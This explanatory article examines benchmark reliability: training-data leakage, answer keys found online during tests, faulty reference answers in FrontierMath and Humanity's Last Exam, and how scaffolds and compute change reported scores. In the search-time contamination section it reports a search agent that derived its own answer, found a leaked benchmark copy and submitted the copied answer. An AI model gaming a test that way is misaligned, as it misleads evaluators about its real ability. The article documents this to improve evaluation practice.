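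Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Al-Lawati and colleagues' figure of 13% comes from an earlier version of the paper. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps. This relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorised text probably explains only part of the overfitting.

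Even the overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Leading models may show no gap even if answers leaked into their training text, because a model that can solve a problem anyway gains little from having seen the answer. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely than clean training text, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and they doubt that the company cleaned the training text for that model alone. On research-level benchmarks, leakage should therefore be easiest to see while scores are low, since knowing the answers can hardly raise the score of a model that already solves 98% of the problems.

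GSM1k also had to pass through commercial companies' servers. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the companies would train on it, but they kept a small reserve of finished problems in case that happened.

### Did GPT-5 Pro do better on the problems OpenAI had?

FrontierMath allows the same comparison at research level. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 problems twice, once on OpenAI's website and once in Epoch AI's usual scaffold. It solved six each time, and eight different problems in total. Five of the eight were among the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see, and three were among the 28 that it could. GPT-5 Pro therefore solved 25% of the problems hidden from OpenAI and 11% of the others, the opposite of what leakage would produce.

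Luck could easily account for this difference. Suppose that the two groups of problems are equally hard and that OpenAI's access made no difference. The eight solved problems are then like eight drawn at random from the 48. The chance that at least five of them come from the unseen group is calculated as follows:

1. There are 377,348,994 ways to choose eight problems from 48.
2. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 unseen problems and 3,276 ways to choose three of the 28 seen ones. Multiplying these gives 50,791,104 ways to get exactly five unseen problems.
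3. Adding the ways to get six, seven or eight unseen problems brings the total to 67,738,914.
4. Dividing this by the number in step 1 gives about 0.18.

A split at least this favourable to the unseen problems would therefore happen by chance about 18% of the time, and this one gives no sign of leakage.

However, a test with only eight solved problems can easily miss a real difference. Researchers commonly treat a result as evidence of a real difference if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Seven seen problems out of the eight solved would not have met that standard, because chance produces at least seven about 7% of the time, so all eight would have had to be seen ones.

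Even if access to a problem had raised GPT-5 Pro's chance of solving it from 10% to 31%, there would be only about a one-in-five chance that all eight solved problems were ones that had been seen.

The split that Epoch AI found is evidence against an effect that large, because such an effect would produce a result at least as favourable to the unseen problems less than 1% of the time. But if access had raised the chance from 10% to only 14%, a result like this would still occur about 8% of the time, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

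All of these figures depend on the assumption that the two groups are equally hard, which later results make doubtful. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the split for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI later published the split for GPT-5.4 Pro. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Solved among the 28 problems OpenAI had | Solved among the 20 held-out problems | Chance of a split at least this favourable to the held-out problems |
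|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 3.5% |

Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". It described GPT-5.4 Pro's difference as not statistically significant. (The usual test also counts equally unlikely splits in the other direction, which raises the 3.5% to about 7%.)

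The three results are not independent, because related models took the same test and solved many of the same problems. Even so, the held-out problems were probably easier for these models, and easier held-out problems can hide leakage. If a model would solve 20% of the seen problems and 50% of the held-out ones without leakage, leakage could raise the first figure to 40% and the model would still score higher on the held-out problems.

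A tester could correct for this by running another company's model that had access to neither group. Suppose this model solved 20% of the problems OpenAI had and 45% of the held-out ones. If an OpenAI model solved 45% of both, the equal scores would be suspicious, because the problems OpenAI had should have been harder for it.

In Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the 53 held-out problems, whose solutions it lacked. Leakage would produce a difference in this direction, but Epoch AI found that this one was not statistically significant. With so few held-out problems, a 95% confidence interval (a range computed by a method that covers the true value 95% of the time) runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points against them. Because OpenAI had the text of all 290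 problems, the comparison can measure only the effect of also having the solutions.

### The unused check in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam should be better suited to this comparison, because it has far more questions and its organisers describe the private set as equal to the public one in quality and difficulty. But there are no published scores on the private set, and Scale AI, one of the organisers, says on the benchmark's leaderboard page that it does not report any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the rise in scores since early 2025 comes from models having learned the public questions.

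The organisers have also begun moving private questions into HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition of the benchmark. The version released in September 2026 replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. If the organisers took mainly hard questions, the remaining private questions are now easier on average, and comparing scores on them with scores on the original public questions could hide some overfitting.

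### Finding the answers during the test

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines *search-time contamination* as a model finding a benchmark's answers online during the test. The researchers gave Humanity's Last Exam to three AI search agents from the company Perplexity and checked the logs for copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. Hugging Face lets a dataset's owner restrict access, but anyone who has access can upload an open copy. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in such a copy and submitted that instead.

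The agent Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on the affected questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. The affected questions could have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which shows that the copies had helped. Because so few questions were affected, the copies add only about half a point to the overall score, but that could still decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

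Other websites may leak answers too. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before the release of Humanity's Last Exam, scores on the benchmark fell, especially for Sonar Deep Research. Part of the drop may be due to the loss of later copies and discussions of the questions, but the date filter may also have removed useful new research or wrongly excluded old pages. The amount of leakage also depends on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

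In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, including exam-preparation sites and forums. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that point to a benchmark's files, pages that contain the question or its source without the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The agent retrieved a page that revealed the answer for nearly a quarter of its questions from MedMCQA, a widely copied set from 2022.

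The leak was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues report that contamination can raise scores by up to 4% on the 149 biomedical questions they used. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious links (20.8%).

The comparison assumes the two groups are equally hard, which may be wrong. On another of the six sets, MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where suspicious links appeared. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying those answers can explain at most 2 points.

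Search agents can also do well on old questions because they can recall the answers without searching and use the web only to confirm them. Like GSM1k, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests for this with new questions modeled on an older benchmark, in this case BrowseComp, which covers facts that are hard to find online. All the new questions concern facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder reports that people found the new questions about as hard as the old ones, but that models with search tools scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower on them. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

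Han and colleagues recommend blocking websites that host the answers and reporting which precautions the testers took. Wang and colleagues also want testers to use private questions and publish the agents' search records.

Epoch AI allowed web search in its manual Tier 4 tests because the problems are not online and mathematicians are free to look up papers. But a search can still let a model bypass the work a problem was meant to test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about and that let the model skip much of the intended mathematics. This was not contamination, since the preprint had nothing to do with the benchmark. The model earned the point for finding and using a relevant paper, which is a useful research skill.

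## How many of the reference answers are wrong, and what does correcting them do to scores?

A wrong reference answer usually makes a model look less capable than it is, because a model that solves the question correctly gets no credit. Epoch AI first estimated that about 7% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty, but in June 2026 it raised the figure to 42%.

### The FrontierMath revision

The 7% estimate dated from the benchmark's original release and covered fatal ambiguities in problem statements as well as mistakes in the answer key or grading script. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025).

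In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI rescored the existing answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other had an error in the problem statement, which made the existing answers unusable. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem is worth about 2 percentage points, so the two corrections could raise a score by about 4 points with no change in the model.

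A much larger correction followed on 11 May 2026, when Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. It had corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The rate was 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems.

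Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". Models ranked similarly on the new version, but their scores were "higher across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### What a wrong key does to a score

The effect of faulty items on a score follows from a short formula. Let *e* be the share of items that are faulty, *A* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *r* the rate at which its answers match the key on the faulty ones. Then:

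observed accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *A* + *e* × *r*

If 42% of the items are faulty, a model that solves 90% of the sound ones and never matches a wrong reference answer scores 0.58 × 0.9, or about 52%. Even a perfect model would score only 58%. The table compares this error rate with the one Epoch AI first estimated, again assuming the model never matches a wrong reference answer.

| Accuracy on sound items | Observed accuracy if 7% are faulty | Observed accuracy if 42% are faulty |
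|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 28% | 17% |
| 60% | 56% | 35% |
| 90% | 84% | 52% |
| 100% | 93% | 58% |

In practice, models match some faulty keys. A model can make the same mistake as the question's author, or make the same assumption that the author forgot to state. If the model in the example matched the key on 20% of the faulty items, it would score 61% instead of 52%.

The points lost equal *e* × (*A* − *r*), so they grow as models improve. When FrontierMath was new and the best models solved less than 2% of it, even a 42% error rate would have lowered their scores by only a point or so. Humanity's Last Exam shows the same pattern. In early 2025 its organisers paid people to report errors, then removed the questions that had been correctly flagged and those whose answers were easy to find by searching. Scale AI reports on the leaderboard page that models scored about the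 same afterwards. Most models were then scoring below 10%, so they had few points to gain from a corrected answer key.

The formula also explains why the FrontierMath rankings barely moved. If no model matches a wrong key, faulty items lower every score by the same proportion and the order stays the same. The order can change if some models match wrong keys more often than others. Suppose 42% of items are faulty. A model that gets 60% of the sound items right and matches 20% of the wrong keys would score 43%. A better model that gets 66% of the sound items right but matches only 5% of the wrong keys would score 40%.

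A very high score is evidence that the answer key is now mostly right. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the revised Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Since the answers are hard to guess, few of the 41 reference answers can still be wrong, unless the model's answers contain the same mistakes.

### Why secrecy slows the discovery of errors

Anyone can check the 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and two outside groups have published audits of them. Outsiders can see only 12 FrontierMath problems. One of those was misprinted until January 2026, and several models had correctly solved the misprinted version. A company whose model fails a private problem usually can't find out whether the model or the answer key was wrong. OpenAI was the exception because it had most of the problems and solutions.

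A public benchmark can still contain wrong answers, but other people can correct them. Omni-MATH, for example, is a public set of 4,428 mathematics problems. The *Dataset Card for Omni-MATH-2* reports edits to 647 of them, or 14.6%, partly to fix formatting.

The organisers of a private benchmark can look for errors in the answer key by comparing models' answers. If several unrelated models give the same 12-digit number and the key has a different one, the key should be rechecked. But this works only once models can solve the problems. In 2024, Epoch AI had to rely on human reviewers, and the problems can take a specialist days. That may be why the early estimates of the error rate were so low.

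Checking reference answers only where models disagree with them also introduces a bias. It finds the wrong answers that lower models' scores but misses the wrong answers that models match, so the corrections will nearly always raise scores.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath Erdős, has no answer key. Models submit proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The remaining risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean, so that a model proves the wrong statement. Epoch AI says that 50 of the 68 translations come from an existing Google collection and that AI wrote the other 18. It warns that some may contain errors.

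### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit titled "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong". It covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to compare each answer with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

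One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms, so a model that named the rarest natural noble gas would have been marked wrong. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it would behave like a noble gas, and that published inventories of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

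The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and added the result to their paper. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers considered closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 30% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. The organisers also rightly argued that experts often disagree about difficult health questions, but a disputed answer is still a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

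In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the key. Internal experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to those that seemed repairable, and the internal experts approved 1,143 revised questions. The reviewers could not establish whether the other 689 were valid.

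The 27% figure understates how much of the benchmark is sound. Many of the repairs changed only the explanation, which isn't scored, and others fixed notation. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the questions that failed the first check were uncertain rather than shown to be wrong.

Some keys were plainly wrong, however. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small "draft" model propose the next token. The main model accepts that token with probability min(1, *P*/*Q*), where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give it. The question was how often the main model accepts if the same model is used for both. *P* then equals *Q*, so the acceptance rate is 1. The key had a rate below 1 because its author was thinking of small rounding differences between chips' calculations.

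The researchers tested the same models before and after the repairs, using questions without images. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions whose statement or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
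| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The repairs left the models' ranking unchanged, apart from breaking a tie, but narrowed some gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 2 points instead of 5. The models' calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, also fell sharply. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's fell from 63 to 28, because many of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

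Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed, which is about 26% for most of these models. The models originally scored between 8% and 20% on those questions, which roughly indicates how often they match a wrong reference answer. These scores probably overstate that rate, because some of the changes only tidied the notation.

With *e* at 26% and *r* at 20%, a model that solved every sound question would score about 79% on the original version, a limit the organisers call the "noise ceiling". Besides HLE-Rolling, they have built a second cleaner edition, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, which the organisers produced with help from research communities.

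### How filtering collects wrong keys

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the way the questions were chosen, since nearly every question with a wrong key passes an adversarial filter. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong keys, and that the organisers keep whatever a certain model fails:

1. Of the 950 sound questions, the model solves 80%, or 760. It fails the other 190.
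2. It gives correct answers to some of the 50 questions with wrong keys, but the automatic comparison rejects them all.
3. The organisers keep 190 + 50 = 240 questions, and 50 of these have wrong keys. That is about 21%.

In general, if a share *w* of the submissions have wrong keys and the model solves a share *s* of those with correct keys, the share of wrong keys after filtering is *w* / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)]. A weak model that solved only 10% of the questions with correct keys would raise the share of wrong keys from 5% to 5.5%. Adversarial filtering therefore raises that share most when the models used as filters are good at answering the submissions.

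Models must have solved most of the questions submitted to Humanity's Last Exam, because only about 13,000 of the more than 70,000 logged attempts passed the filter. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, and human reviewers then removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an initial error rate of 3.3% would be enough to produce the organisers' figure of 18%, and about 5.5% would produce FutureHouse's 30%. The contributors may therefore have been fairly careful, and the filter may have concentrated their mistakes.

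The scores that Zhai and colleagues report fit this explanation. A sound question could pass the filter only if it was too hard for the models, but an easy question could pass if it was faulty. Repaired questions should therefore be easier than unchanged ones. Judging by the scores, Grok 4.1 solved about 43% of the repaired questions and 24% of the unchanged ones, while GPT-5.2 solved about 52% and 40%.

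The difference may have other causes. The unchanged questions include uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. The experts also looked at models' answers while making the repairs, which may have drawn them towards answers that models tend to give.

Any later selection for difficulty also raises the share of wrong keys. Artificial Analysis reports scores on a hard subset of the revised CritPt, which leaves out 30 of the 70 challenges because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Those models' success is good evidence that the 30 keys are right, so any wrong keys are probably among the other 40. Three wrong keys there would make up 4% of the full set but 7.5% of the hard subset.

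Faulty items are overrepresented among the questions a strong model fails. If 42% of a benchmark's items are faulty, and a model solves 90% of the sound ones but never matches a wrong reference answer, 88% of its apparent failures are on faulty items. Someone studying those failures to learn what the model can't do would mostly be looking at errors in the benchmark.

### Was 30% of FrontierMath out of reach?

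In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve with any number of attempts. Between them, the models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI extrapolated that the total would level off below 70%. It set aside 10% of all the problems as possibly faulty and judged that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for existing models.

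The 30% beyond the limit is 87 problems. Epoch AI's calculation treated 29 of these as faulty and the other 58 as too hard. Version 2 implies many more faults. If the 43% rate for Tiers 1–3 as a whole also applies to the private problems, about 124 of the 290 were faulty, which is more than enough to account for all 87.

However, models may have received credit for some of the faulty problems. A missing assumption does no harm if every solver makes it anyway, and a grader that rejects some correct answers may accept others. Faulty problems could still explain the entire limit if models could get credit for at most 37 of the 124 (30%).

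If the faults instead had no effect on whether models got credit, only about 37 of the 87 problems beyond the limit would be faulty, and the other 50 would be too hard. But Epoch AI called the errors critical, so they seem likely to have had some effect. Faulty problems therefore probably account for between 43% and all of the limit.

To check its conclusion, Epoch AI had picked ten problems that no model had solved and given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none. Wrong reference answers would produce the same result, so these failures alone don't show that the problems were too hard.

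Epoch AI's estimate was still correct as a prediction of scores on the original version, where a model can miss a problem because it is too hard or because the answer key is wrong. But the estimate gave little support to the claim that a fifth of the problems were too difficult. Fable 5's later score of 87% does not settle whether they were too difficult for the models of October 2025, because Fable 5 is newer and stronger. Running those earlier models on the corrected problems would test the claim directly.

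The same article mentioned a projection that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Fable 5 passed 70% in June, but on the corrected version. If models could never match an incorrect reference answer, the highest possible score on the original version would have been about 57%.

### Why old and new scores do not form one trend

GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on Tiers 1–3 before the revision, and Fable 5 scored 87% after it, in June. If 43% of the original problems were faulty and GPT-5.4 Pro matched none of their reference answers, its 50% corresponds to about 87% of the sound problems, the same as Fable 5's score. If it matched the reference answers on 20% of the faulty problems, it solved about 73% of the sound ones, and the real gain was about 14 points. In either case, most of the 37-point difference between the two scores would come from the new answer key.

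Revisions often change other things too, which makes the scores even harder to compare.

| Revised edition | Items | What the organisers corrected | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath v2 | 338 | 135 problems | 12 problems removed |
| HLE-Rolling | Updated regularly | Errors found by internal checks and outside experts | Harder private questions replaced some easy ones |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Questions cleaned and refined | Smaller set, with images in 27% of questions instead of 14% |
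| CritPt v2 | 70 | Underspecified statements, errors and typos | Artificial Analysis now lets models run code and gives them up to 50 turns |

When a model can't process images, Artificial Analysis still scores it on all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, including the 272 with an image. The model has to answer those from the text alone, so it would struggle to score much above 73% even if every reference answer were correct.

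CritPt's creators and other physicists reviewed its challenges for version 2. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2, as the best score on the original. The seven models used to choose version 2's hard subset all solved the same 30 of its 70 challenges every time, so each must have scored at least 43% on that version. The corrections may explain some of the difference, but code tools also help, and they more than doubled GPT-5's score in the original tests. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the same model on both versions with the same tools.

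Artificial Analysis keeps its results for the two versions on separate pages. When the CritPt team improved the grading program in November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on version 2 so that all the version 2 scores follow the same rules.

Testers can include older models in a new trend by rerunning them on the revised edition. If a model is no longer available, the organisers can compare its old answers with those of newer models on the unchanged problems. FrontierMath has 203 of these, and because its organisers hold the records of each run, they could publish this comparison without revealing any questions.

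## Why do two testers report different scores for the same model?

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested o3 soon after its release in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The gap was wider for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI (2025) reported in January 2025 that o3-mini solved more than 32% of the problems with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

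Two testers can report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake, because scores depend on test conditions. OpenAI and Epoch AI tested o3 under different conditions. OpenAI's December results included a second, lower score for o3 that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

### What is known about the o3 and o3-mini gaps

When Epoch AI published its o3 result, it suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computation or tested a different set of problems. OpenAI might also have tested a different version of the model. Good evidence supports some of these explanations, but others are still guesses.

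The model version certainly differed for o3. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, had tested a preview of o3 in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that it offered less computation than the preview.

On ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with more. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. These results don't show how much the version affected FrontierMath scores, partly because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. There is no public evidence of a different version of o3-mini.

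Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it did a lot of computation while answering. According to a comment by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, summarised in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's result for o3-mini took drastically longer reasoning than users could get, and the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes.

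Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* confirms that OpenAI tested o3-mini with its own scaffold on a subset of FrontierMath. Epoch AI did not have the scaffold's code, so it could not tell how much the scaffold contributed to the score. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold for o3, but this is unconfirmed.

OpenAI's December test of o3 cannot have used the same set of problems as Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI's set of 290 dates from February 2025. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. A rough calculation shows that this difference is too small to explain the whole gap:

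1. A score of 25% on 180 problems means that o3 solved 45.
2. Suppose that all 180 were still in the larger set, and that o3 could solve none of the 110 others. It would then score 45/290, or 15.5%.
3. Epoch AI measured about 10%, or 29 problems. So o3 must have failed at least 16 problems in Epoch AI's test that it had solved in OpenAI's.

| Proposed cause | o3: over 25% against about 10% | o3-mini: over 32% against 11% |
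|---|---|---|
| Different model version | Documented | Conjecture |
| More computation | Documented | Reported by Epoch AI's lead mathematician |
| Different scaffold | Conjecture | Documented, but its effect is unknown |
| Different problems | Documented, but can't explain the whole gap | Documented, but its effect is unknown |

OpenAI's access to most of the problems would not by itself produce such a gap, because a model that had learned the answers should do well no matter who tested it.

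OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives a later o3 score of 15.8%, with Python as the only tool. This is about 9 points below OpenAI's original score and about 6 points above Epoch AI's, so more than half of the 15-point gap between the original scores is a difference between two of OpenAI's own tests.

The two organisations reported similar scores for some other models. OpenAI reported 26.3% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think longer, and Epoch AI measured 27%. OpenAI reported 15.4% for o4-mini, and *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives Epoch AI's results as 15% to 19%.

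### How much does each setting change a score?

Several conditions changed at once between the two o3 tests. Other experiments come closer to changing one at a time.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tool added | GPT-5 on CritPt | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| Web search added to the code tool | GPT-5 on CritPt | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning effort raised from medium to high | GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 25% | 27% |
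| Token budget multiplied by ten | GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 25% | 29% |
| physics-intern scaffold added | Kimi K2.6 on CritPt | 8.0% | 21.4% |

Tools increased both GPT-5's average score on CritPt and the number of challenges it could solve reliably. Zhu and colleagues counted the challenges it solved in at least four of five runs and found two without tools, four with code, and six with code and web search.

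The run with web search used about ten times as many tokens as other reasoning models, mostly because of the text it retrieved. Epoch AI counts such input towards its token limit on FrontierMath, so a model that searches a lot under such a rule has fewer tokens left for reasoning.

Web search can also change which problems a model solves without raising its score. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 27% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 in a typical run, slightly less than GPT-5 with the larger token budget. But over 16 runs it solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run.

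Scores can differ because testers set different token limits. Epoch AI first tested GPT-5 on FrontierMath with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, then raised the limit to a million. The model had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, or about nine, yet it solved about 12 more with the new one. Even if the higher limit let it solve all nine, that leaves about three more, which may be due to chance or to the model working longer because the prompt gave it a higher limit.

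Epoch AI meant to run these tests at high reasoning effort, but a bug set the effort to medium. Even a careful tester can therefore unknowingly report the wrong setting.

Testers may run the same model with different scaffolds, which can change its score. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) describes a scaffold that divides a physics problem among nine agents that run on the same language model with different instructions. A planner chooses a strategy, other agents derive results or write and run code, and a reviewer tries to refute each result before the system accepts it. A critic can reopen accepted results. With this scaffold, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored more than two and a half times as high on CritPt as without it.

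The gain came from more than the division of labour. The agents could also run code, which had more than doubled GPT-5's score, and they used about 15 times as many tokens as Kimi did alone.

They also avoided a token limit that had stopped Kimi from answering. When Hugging Face ran Kimi alone on its own hardware, the model solved four of the 70 challenges (5.7%). On 56 of them, it reached a cap of about 65,000 output tokens before answering. If it had solved those at the same rate as the 14 it finished, it would have solved 20 of the 70, more than the 15 that physics-intern solved, but the unfinished challenges were probably harder.

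Hugging Face also compared four methods on CritPt's public quantum challenge, using the model Gemini 3 Flash. A single response was correct in 2 of 40 runs (5%). A method that generates many answers and repeatedly combines them cost about 20 times as much and succeeded 35% of the time. A simpler scaffold, with one agent managing helpers, reached 85%, and physics-intern succeeded in all 20 runs.

Spending more on computation therefore helped less than organising the work. But the two best systems could run code. The comparison also covers only one fairly easy problem, and the developers could use its published answer while building their system.

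Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI also found that scores for open-weight models depended on which company hosted them. Some hosts cut responses short, and one did not receive the requested reasoning-effort setting. Anthropic found that errors in its own computing system caused up to 6% of tasks to fail in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

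The choice of harness still has a large effect on the newest models' scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the standard harness, which let the model keep notes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Testing with the second harness also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

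### Why the effects look so large at low scores

The code tool raised GPT-5's score on full CritPt challenges by 5.4 points, more than doubling it. It raised the score on the easier checkpoints by a similar 4.3 points, from 14.4% to 18.7%, but that was a relative increase of less than a third.

This is partly because any gain looks large when divided by a small starting score. Long problems also magnify small improvements. In a rough model that Epoch AI uses, a problem has *k* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, so it solves the whole problem with probability *p*ᵏ. Suppose a tool raises *p* from 85% to 90%:

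- On a three-step problem, the chance of success rises from 61% to 73%, or by about a fifth.
- On a 20-step problem, it rises from 3.9% to 12.2%, or about threefold.

A modest improvement in test conditions can therefore triple a score. If a company tests its old model alone and its new one in a better scaffold, readers may credit the new model with the whole gain. Hugging Face's CritPt results for two of Google's models show how misleading such a comparison could be.

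| Model | Alone | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |

Pro in the scaffold scores 3.7 times as high as Flash alone. Under matching conditions, Pro scores only about twice as high as Flash, and the scaffold accounts for the rest of the difference.

The gain from a scaffold varies between models, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Hugging Face's preliminary tests suggested that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 benefit less from the physics-intern scaffold. A tester has to run both models with and without the scaffold to separate its effect from the model's.

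Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product for measuring the best that current systems can do. Scores from one should not be compared with scores from the other. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro running in physics-intern beat the highest CritPt score at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro's 30.6%, by about half a challenge out of 70. This does not show that Gemini is the better model.

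### Where companies' scores held up

On GPQA Diamond, a simpler test of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, companies' own scores were close to independent ones. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own.

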